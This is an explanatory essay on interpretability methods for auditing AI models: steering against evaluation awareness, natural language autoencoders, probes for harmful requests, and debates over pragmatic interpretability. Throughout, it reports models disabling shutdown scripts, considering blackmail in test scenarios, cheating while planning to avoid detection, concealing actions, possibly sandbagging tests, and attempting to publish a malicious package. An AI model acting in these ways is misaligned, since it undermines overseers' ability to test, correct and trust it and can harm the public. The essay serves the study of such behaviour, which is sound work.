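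Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests significantly less often, and some of them also brought misbehaviour back. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other tests:

| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
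| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8 to 9 per cent figure is a maximum. Most directions produced misbehaviour in at most 5 per cent of the situations, and some produced none.

### Whether the steering itself caused the misbehaviour

Steering strongly enough in any direction can disrupt a model's thinking, and a confused model might delete a file for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic's researchers therefore repeated the first experiment with ten randomly chosen features, steering against each at the same strength as before. Mentions of tests fell by less, and the model never misbehaved. If steering at that strength in any direction caused misbehaviour 8 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing none in just 100 independent runs would be about 1 in 4,000. The control is weaker evidence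 about the directions that produced only one or two cases, because a 1 per cent effect would fail to appear in 100 runs more than a third of the time.

The random features are also an inexact control for the directions from contrasting prompts, because those directions varied in length, while the researchers gave all the features the same length. A stricter control would steer against features that are just as active on these prompts but unrelated to tests, such as one for business emails.

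Another possibility is that some directions combine recognition of a test with a tendency to behave ethically, so that steering removes both. Anthropic could not rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the text that activates the features does not suggest that they represent ethics.

In the compliance-scan situation, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered against a direction that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation, it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, and unsteered models usually write such reasoning when they misbehave. The steering may simply have made the model reason less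 well.

The researchers also looked for the same connection without steering, in 1,000 responses from the early version of the model, which mentioned tests less often. Among the responses that did not mention a test, stronger activation of the four features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to matter in normal operation too, but they explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

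### What the experiment changed

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* interpreted the findings as a sign that the model had learned to recognise a set-up and avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. Anthropic suspects the more innocent explanation that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, steering mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing aims of its own. In one case, the steered model kept a mine at maximum output after learning that the runoff was poisoning nearby villagers.

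The comparison of early and late versions also found no feature for deception or secrecy that grew stronger. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, with good reason, because dictionaries can miss features, as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did.

If the steering worked as intended, evaluation awareness could account for about three-quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the invented temptations, since suppressing it reversed up to 8 or 9 points of the 11-point improvement. It would account for much less of the improvement on the sabotage test, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40 per cent of the time. Both estimates could be too low, because the steering may not have suppressed all of it.

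The experiment therefore changed how much the auditors could conclude from a perfect score. It did not stop the release, and Anthropic still judged that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy models available. Anthropic also recommended making the examination of model internals a standard part of pre-release testing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the graph of the steering results "really great" in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

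### Suppressing awareness in later models

The invented temptations closely resembled situations that Anthropic had used to train Sonnet 4.5, so the model had in effect been trained for the test. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of online notes by an outside researcher, Anthropic stopped training on such situations for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, and removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged the model to reason about tests.

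Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, so its remarks alone suggested that the change had failed. But when Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 against evaluation awareness, its rate of misbehaviour hardly changed. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. The steering experiment thus distinguished how often a model recognises a test from how much that recognition affects its behaviour.

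Anthropic had steered only at the middle layer, and some remarks about tests remained. Hua wanted a stronger version of the experiment, with steering at several layers, which might remove them all. If it did, Hua would be somewhat more confident that the unspoken awareness had gone too. Another researcher replied that a direction might control the model's willingness to mention a test as well as its recognition of one, so the remarks could disappear while the recognition remained. Hua expects the remarks and the recognition to decrease together, especially when the direction comes from contrasting prompts instead of examples of the remarks.

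Hua's own group tested steering on models it had trained to behave one way in tests and another in real use, so it knew what steering should reveal. Steering brought out the real-use behaviour on test prompts. This is good evidence that steering can reveal such a difference, at least when deliberate training created it.

Results from later models vary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. He agrees that this awareness was not yet distorting the test results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention them less. With Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in earlier models, and Anthropic released it anyway. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's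 internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, let auditors check whether a model suspects it is being tested, without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic used them in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected customers. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer. Sometimes the model declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but the autoencoder's explanations contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

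Anthropic then measured how often this happened elsewhere, giving the rates for "Claude" without specifying a version:

| Text the model was processing | Signs of evaluation awareness in the explanations |
|---|---|
| A test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

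In the coding test, the model never mentioned its suspicion, so reading its responses would not have revealed it. Of the findings in these audits, this one is the most likely to have been discovered first by examining the model's internals.

The low rate on real conversations shows that the autoencoder does not describe everything as a test. But most conversations on claude.ai are probably quite unlike a long coding task, so real coding work would be a better comparison. A harder problem is that the explanations may include inferences made by the verbalizer, which writes them, and not by the audited model. The verbalizer might recognise a well-known benchmark from information in the activations even if the audited model had not. This would produce high rates on tests and low rates on real traffic, the pattern Anthropic found. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the explanations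 and tries to confirm what they suggest by other methods.

These rates also do not measure how much awareness affects a score. Even a low rate of unspoken awareness could matter more on a blackmail test than on a programming benchmark, because a model that recognises the blackmail test can pass just by declining, while one that recognises the benchmark still has to solve the problem.

Compute also limits the search. Anthropic considers it impractical to apply an autoencoder to every token of a long transcript, so auditors have to choose where to look and may miss a suspicion that appears elsewhere.

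### Explaining misbehaviour already seen

Much of the other evidence from model internals in Anthropic's recent system cards concerns behaviour that testers had already noticed. For example, Opus 4.5 sometimes left out concerning information about Anthropic during tests. Its system card describes follow-up work that monitored the model's features during this kind of deception.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. The most useful result it has described came from natural language autoencoders. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders' explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers could notice the fault without interpretability, but finding its cause gives a developer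 something to correct. A wrong explanation would do little harm here because researchers can check the training data directly.

Anthropic made more use of features in its audit of Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists several, including features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers identified which features mattered causally by using gradients, which estimate how a small change in a feature would affect the output. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suggests that this work, the measurement of unspoken evaluation awareness and a frank discussion of the limits of oversight may together be the card's most innovative aspect.

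In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and natural language autoencoders indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The cheating was visible in the model's behaviour, but the autoencoders added evidence that it may have intended to hide it. This evidence matters because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut while planning to hide it is more worrying than one that does so by mistake.

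In its alignment risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that the model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. It still concludes that this behaviour does not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, and that the model is not capable enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

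Claude Mythos 5, a later model, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while taking them. This makes it less likely that the model simply didn't know the actions were forbidden, a problem that clearer instructions might solve. Such instructions probably won't help if the model represents an action as wrong and takes it anyway. As with Mythos Preview's cheating, however, the conclusion depends on interpreting the internal evidence correctly.

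### Internal evidence in the Risk Reports

System cards describe individual findings, while Anthropic's risk reports use all the evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Interpretability played a small part in the early risk reports. The Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven considerations supporting the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. Anthropic's broader Risk Report from February 2026 describes the work in the same way.

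In an external review of the sabotage report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, restates Anthropic's related claim that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic bases this claim on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and external testing. Since all four support the same conclusion, it is hard to tell how much weaker the case would be without interpretability.

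In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. This official judgement changed because of what models had done, rather than because of an examination of their internals.

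Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that much of the August report depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence for this is that the models perform poorly on tests of concealed reasoning and action, but a model with such capabilities might recognise the tests and fail on purpose. Zvi considers the interpretability evidence from natural language autoencoders some reassurance on this point.

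He is less convinced by the report's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines alignment assessments. He thinks it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, because such a model would have a stronger reason to behave differently in tests. The modest effects of suppressing awareness in fairly well-behaved models may therefore be a poor guide to the effects in a dangerously misaligned one. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

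The August report defines a computation as misaligned if it influences, or could plausibly influence, what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. The report adds that this understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist, and that misaligned computation need not be observable. The definition is sensible, but it includes problems that no current audit could detect.

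Auditors can count only the problems they find, so they can't tell from the audit alone what fraction of a model's problems they found. This would make it difficult to check on a commercial model whether Amodei's hope that interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 has been met. In AuditBench, however, Sheshadri and colleagues knew that there were 56 models with implanted behaviours, so they could calculate how often the investigator failed.

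Using several methods helps to some extent. If examining internals keeps revealing serious problems that behavioural tests missed, more probably remain. If it reveals none, there may be few left, or both methods may miss the same problems.

Later events sometimes reveal problems that an audit missed. Zvi points out that in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. This was a failure of monitoring rather than interpretability, but it shows that auditors can miss a serious problem for a long time.

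The misalignment that Anthropic considers most concerning occurred in an incident where Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

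These edits tested how the model responded to different information but did not directly examine what it had represented during the attack. Hua asked whether Anthropic had applied natural language autoencoders or activation oracles to the model's activations, or had steered it towards treating the situation as real. He also objected to confident claims about what a model believes, because there is no reliable way to establish this. Such steering would resemble the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. If it stopped the attack, and steering in random directions at the same strength did not, the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation probably mattered. If the attack continued, either the belief made little difference or the steering failed to change it.

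## Google DeepMind's turn to task-based measures

Anthropic's researchers changed what auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could conclude by steering the model, although they understood little of how it worked. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the rest of the field should learn from this. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier reverse engineered the network that adds numbers on a circle. In December 2025, he and his colleagues announced in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that they had given up on complete reverse engineering. They would now judge their work by whether it helped with measurable tasks, chosen for their relevance to the safety of future AI, and they urged other researchers to do the same.

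The team calls this pragmatic interpretability. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's researchers had listed their two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs. Much of the evidence that changed their minds came from trying to apply SAEs to tasks.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported their main experiment in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with a task as hard as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already make some easier task possible. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which SAEs had a plausible advantage.

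Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, which classifies a prompt using a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. An SAE probe uses only one or a few SAE features. They expected the linear probe to do better on prompts like those in its training data, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

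They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from different sources. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training, and used two of the six jailbreaks only in the prompts from different sources. They also put harmful text inside harmless instructions, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model.

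Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and similar ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

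They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, to see whether the SAE had preserved the relevant information:

| Activations given to the linear probe | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Rebuilt by the standard SAE (drop in score) | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Rebuilt by the SAE with chat training (drop in score) | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

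On unfamiliar prompts, the original probe puts about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. With the standard SAE's reconstructions, the error rate rises to about one in 20. The SAE had lost information that matters for recognising harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have shown the loss.

The linear probe was already nearly perfect on this task, so the SAE probes could have matched it but not beaten it. The SAEs had also helped the linear probe by exposing a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could therefore succeed just by detecting questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have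 learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. Or the right features may exist in the model but be missing or distorted in the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so restricting a probe to a few features would not steer it towards the right ones. They suspected a mixture of these, and became less sure that even an ideal SAE would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

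### Other comparisons with simple methods

One disappointing task would not have been enough to change the team's direction, but other researchers were finding similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested SAE probes where ordinary probes might struggle, such as with very few examples, many wrong labels, or far more examples of one class than the other. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance.

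In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers report that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline, a simpler method for comparison. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more convincing. But it is not an independent check on Google DeepMind's work, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors.

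Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on steering by Wu and colleagues, who developed the AxBench benchmark, and on unlearning (trying to remove particular knowledge from a model) by Farrell and colleagues. SAEBench has since turned the unlearning experiment into a standard test, so researchers can check whether newer SAEs do better.

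A few results were positive. A group at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, because they could pick up evidence spread through a prompt. Kantamneni and Engels later found that SAE probes did not consistently have this kind of advantage over a probe with its own attention mechanism. SAEs also did well on some simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use to search text).

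Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a single failure would not settle whether SAEs are useful, because nobody knows in advance which tasks suit them. They were more troubled by how hard it was to find an important task on which SAEs convincingly beat simpler methods, which should have been easier if SAEs were a big step forward. The team therefore moved most of its effort away from SAE research, but said that SAEs were still worth using and that others should continue to study their flaws.

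### Where sparse autoencoders still help

The team still recommends SAEs for finding things that researchers did not know to look for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the December post, Nanda said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at this but do worse than linear probes and simple steering at detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind.

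His team's best example is a project on hallucination, in which models invent facts. While looking through SAE features, the researchers found some that seemed to be active on the names of people and things the model knew about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Finding some direction that disrupts a model's willingness to answer is not hard, but this result is more interesting because the researchers had found the features without using refusals in their search.

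The question-mark feature is a more ordinary example of the same use. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni and Engels found accidental patterns without an SAE, by looking at the passages of ordinary text that a linear probe rated most highly. So an SAE may make discovery easier without being necessary for it. To measure the advantage, researchers would have to compare how many useful hypotheses they produce in the same amount of time with an SAE and with simpler tools.

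### From a real goal to a proxy task

The December post is mainly about how to choose and run a research project. A project that follows its advice has four steps:

1. Name the real goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are tested.
2. Choose a proxy task on a current model. If solving it would not make the researchers more confident of progress towards the real goal, they should choose another.
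3. Try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering and training a probe.
4. Develop something more complicated only if these fail, and compare it with them.

One project that the team supervised aimed to control what a model learns from training data that contains a misleading cue nobody can remove. As a proxy task, the researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by identifying the directions for unwanted concepts and removing them from the activations during training. This also prevented some cases of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely.

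A proxy task can test understanding. Auditing games count, and so does any falsifiable prediction, such as that a particular change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. However, the team does not want researchers to validate findings only in interpretability's own terms. Showing that a feature appears to represent evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than showing that steering a model along an evaluation-awareness direction changes how often it attempts blackmail.

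Researchers can also begin from curiosity, but the team suggests that they set a time limit (its own target is two weeks) and then look for a task that would show whether they have found anything. It prefers that they explore current large models, because toy networks, GPT-2 small and models with implanted behaviours differ so much from leading systems that a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk of those models. Under this advice, much work on circuits would need a stronger justification than the circuit being interesting.

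None of this requires looking inside a model, and the team says its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It includes any attempt to explain a model's behaviour, even from outputs alone, and any use of the model's internals, whether or not this explains anything.

The team credits several people with making similar arguments first, including Samuel Marks, who led the hidden-objective auditing game at Anthropic, and Stephen Casper, a researcher outside the AI companies. Marks had called for tests on "downstream" tasks, meaning practical uses of an interpretability method. The team's main addition is the named goal. A downstream task can show that a finding is true, but the finding may still be unimportant.

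The team argues for changing now partly because current models show at least hints of evaluation awareness and scheming, which researchers could study mostly in theory before 2025. It also expects its work to matter most if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, arrives within two to five years. But it would favour frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with regular feedback progresses faster.

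### Models that resisted shutdown

The team's clearest case for starting with simple methods concerns a model that works through maths problems on a computer. The model learns that the computer will shut down before the work is done, and it finds the shutdown script, which it can disable. Some models disabled the script even when their instructions included "please let us shut you down".

This would be alarming if the models were trying to preserve themselves. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda described how Rajamanoharan investigated whether they were. Rajamanoharan began by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The model often reasoned that it had been told to solve the problems and couldn't do so if the computer shut down. Sometimes it reasoned that the situation was so artificial that getting round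 the script might be the real task.

Rajamanoharan then changed the prompt to test whether the model was confused about what its user wanted. The resistance disappeared when the prompt said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and also when it said that another model would finish the work. The model did not resist even when a further version of the prompt warned that, after it completed the task, its operators would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one.

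That last version is the best evidence against self-preservation. Because the deletion came after the maths problems were finished, a model trying to survive would have a reason to interfere, but one that cared only about the problems would not. The team had planned to use more complicated methods if necessary, but stopped because it didn't need them.

The written reasoning alone would have been weaker evidence. In another study that Nanda worked on, researchers asked models to compare two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers and supported each with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the order. In the shutdown study, the team used the written reasoning to form a hypothesis, then tested it by changing the prompts.

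The explanation may not apply to every model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarification. Google DeepMind's team speculates that these models treat the script as another coding puzzle, but could not investigate them because they are not open.

One reader of the December post raised the more general concern that simple methods may work on current models because those models don't resist them. For instance, prefilling a model's reply can sometimes extract a secret, but a more capable model might detect the prefill. The reader suggested training a model to expect prefilling, then comparing prefilling with methods that use the model's internals. Another commenter accepted using models with implanted behaviours for a narrow test of this kind, but doubted that open-ended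 exploration of them would reveal much about real systems.

### Curiosity and planning for impact

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have had even less chance if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Ngo wants more research aimed at understanding something fundamental about intelligence. Such research might let people know in advance that a safety method will work.

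Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes through smaller improvements. Monitoring a model's reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be certain beforehand that it would. His disagreement with Ngo is therefore partly about AI risk. Ngo thinks piecemeal methods help only if people get lucky, and can backfire, while Shah expects them to reduce the risk substantially on average.

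The team agrees with Ngo's argument about science more than this exchange suggests. It thinks undirected research may well produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But it believes too many interpretability researchers already work this way because they enjoy it. Neither side has much evidence about the right balance. Newton and Darwin show that curiosity can lead to enormous discoveries, but they are famous because they succeeded, so their examples can't show how often curiosity fails. The team also says it finds it hard to tell how many people are pursuing ambitious reverse engineering.

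David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, gave a longer defence of basic science at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability with glassmaking in Venice around 1600. Spectacles were an extremely valuable use of fine glass, and the telescope was soon useful for spotting distant ships, but Galileo learned the most by pointing it at the sky, where it had no practical use. Bau thinks researchers should use AI to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, because it is a second example of intelligence and one they can take apart.

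A reader pointed out that Galileo was already absorbed in the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and so had a good reason to look. Bau agreed and revised the essay, which brought the story closer to the team's advice to explore where important discoveries seem likely. Bau still differs from the team in having goals besides safety. He thinks it most important that people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable, and would like interpretability to teach them things that AI systems have learned. A method could do this without helping anyone audit a model. The team accepts that researchers with different goals would choose different tasks, but thinks they should still check their insights against something objective.

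Jack Lindsey, whose team ran the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, uses tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end. His team picks an interesting question, tries many tools and follows whatever looks promising. The Sonnet experiment began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They then tested whether the direction could make the model harder to jailbreak.

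Lindsey's experience weakens the case for choosing a task first, since the team's own leading example did not start with one. Steering Sonnet to misbehave as often as possible would also have ruined the experiment, because the researchers wanted to measure its misbehaviour accurately. The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something new. Most researchers have neither advantage, so they need deadlines more. This is plausible, but it means the procedure does more to prevent wasted effort than to produce discoveries.

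### Whether the ambitious programme was a mistake

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but thought the field should have expected it. He had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, which is why he had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems. He blamed its long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

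The team gives a partial answer in its December post. It agrees that progress has been disappointing and that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach. The obstacles it lists include self-repair, the errors that remain even as SAEs get larger, and models' current use of long chains of reasoning and tools. But it describes the ambitious programme as one bet among several, says it might still succeed with more time, and points to useful discoveries made along the way, such as models that plan ahead. The team also asks whether it is "just giving up" and answers that in a strict sense it is, but only on a method, not on making AI safe.

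Hendrycks's prediction was right about this team's experience, but the March 2025 results do not support a broader case against studying internals, because the linear probe that detected harmful intent almost perfectly also reads activations. The results contradicted the claim that breaking activations into interpretable features would improve such a detector. They do not test Leo Gao's argument that only an explanation of the mechanism will show when a safety method is about to stop working, since they concern how well a method works now.

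### Proxies that displace understanding

A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a test full of these admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The team advises researchers to regularly check for ways their proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to replace it when it does. This is sensible, but the real goal usually concerns models that do not exist yet, so researchers may have no direct way to notice the divergence.

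In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh worries that the proxy will replace understanding as the aim. An interpretability project can succeed in two different ways, by teaching people something about a model or by improving a useful measurement. Interpretability tools take more effort than simple ones. If researchers keep only the projects that beat simple baselines, they will drop some that taught them a great deal. Yogesh would rather each researcher commit to one of the two aims.

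The team answers that a successful prediction can itself count as the result, and that comparisons with baselines are required mainly when researchers propose a better method. Researchers who set out to explain something need to show that their explanation predicts something non-obvious. If followed carefully, this standard would protect much of the work that Yogesh wants to save. But the team also says that insights about models far from future systems are mostly not useful in themselves and serve to show which methods work. It valued its discovery about familiar names mainly as evidence that SAEs can reveal the unexpected, while someone who wanted to know how models decide what they know would value it differently.

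Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Yogesh concludes that it may fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool, because its explanations can be false and nobody can trace them to particular parts of an activation. The first criticism is fair, but the evidence doesn't fully support the second. In the auditing game without training data, an NLA helped auditors find the hidden motive despite its errors.

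### Task-based tests in 2026

That result is compatible with the team's approach. Training an NLA is complicated, but the team doesn't object to complicated methods that verifiably do better on an important task. *AuditBench*, where scaffolded prompting beat the white-box tools, gives more support to trying simple methods first.

*AuditBench* also partly supports the warning about models that resist simple methods. It trained its models to resist prefilling, and prefilling did not help the investigator, although other black-box tools did. This suggests that auditors can't rely on any one simple method to keep working, and that they should repeat the comparison with internal tools as models change.

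Steering against evaluation awareness has remained useful in Anthropic's audits, though its effects have differed between models. This supports the team's choice of example, but the work was Anthropic's and began before the December post. The 2026 results are difficult to credit to the change in approach, because many of the researchers involved already favoured practical tests. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were working on pragmatic interpretability, and lists researchers from several institutions.

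Ambitious work has continued alongside the task-based approach, including the Alignment Research Center's attempts to explain very small networks completely. Under the team's proposal, this work should also be judged by whether it eventually helps with a task that matters. In the shutdown study, reading the model's reasoning and editing a few prompts took little time and gave a convincing answer, which sets a demanding baseline for internal tools. These tools are more likely to be useful on a model whose written reasoning conceals its motives, but researchers would need another way of knowing those motives to check what the tools found.

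## Anthropic's aim of detecting most model problems by 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not define these terms or propose a test. The goal is Anthropic's best-known target for interpretability, and it is much broader than Google DeepMind's approach. The team there wants each project to name a task whose results it can measure.

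The target is a practical result, so Anthropic could meet it without explaining everything a model computes. It could even use tools that are hard to understand, such as natural language autoencoders, if they detected enough problems.

### The goal and the "MRI for AI"

The 2027 goal is easy to confuse with a prediction in the same essay. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI". The long-run aim is a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit.

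Amodei's strong bet means that he thinks the result is likely, but he gave no probability for the 2027 goal, and a company can reasonably set a goal that it will probably miss. The two dates are easiest to reconcile if the 2027 goal is also less demanding, perhaps because it covers only most problems and only the models of that time. Anthropic could therefore miss the goal without refuting his bet, or meet it without anyone having built the MRI.

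Amodei wants to hurry because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, several years before the "MRI for AI" is ready. He considers it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

### What the wording leaves open

"Model problems" could include anything from answering in the wrong language to sabotaging research. The phrase could refer to a model's tendency to behave badly or to a single instance of bad behavior.

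Whether a tool detects "most" problems depends on how they are counted. Suppose a model has 100 problems, of which 95 are minor habits and five could cause serious harm. A tool that found 80 of the minor ones and none of the serious ones would detect 80 per cent of the problems but be little use for safety. Counting only serious problems would avoid this, but people would have to agree on which are serious. Nobody knows the total for a real model under either method.

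"Reliably" might describe how often a tool finds a problem that is present, or how rarely it reports one that is not. A tool that flagged every model would miss no problematic models, but it would also flag every model that had no problem.

It is also unclear whether interpretability must find the problems by itself. Amodei expected to use the checkup together with methods for training and aligning models, and noted in a footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. But when auditors combine several tools, a success does not show how much interpretability contributed. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) described the goal as reliably detecting "most AI model problems by 2027", which, as worded, Anthropic could meet with behavioural tests alone.

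Finally, "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. On the stricter reading, the deadline is 1 January 2027.

### How many auditing games it would take

A falsifiable version of the goal might use auditing games. A red team would implant serious defects in many models, and auditors with interpretability tools would have to identify more than half of them. Comparing their results with those of a second group, given the same time but not those tools, would show how much the tools contributed.

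The number of games needed is simple to calculate if the auditors win them all. If their true detection rate is *p* and the result of one game does not affect the others, their chance of winning all *n* games is *p*ⁿ. At a rate of 50 per cent, they would win five out of five only 3.1 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). This is below 5 per cent, so five straight wins support a detection rate above 50 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Four straight wins would not be enough, because auditors with a 50 per cent rate would win all four 6.25 per cent of the time.

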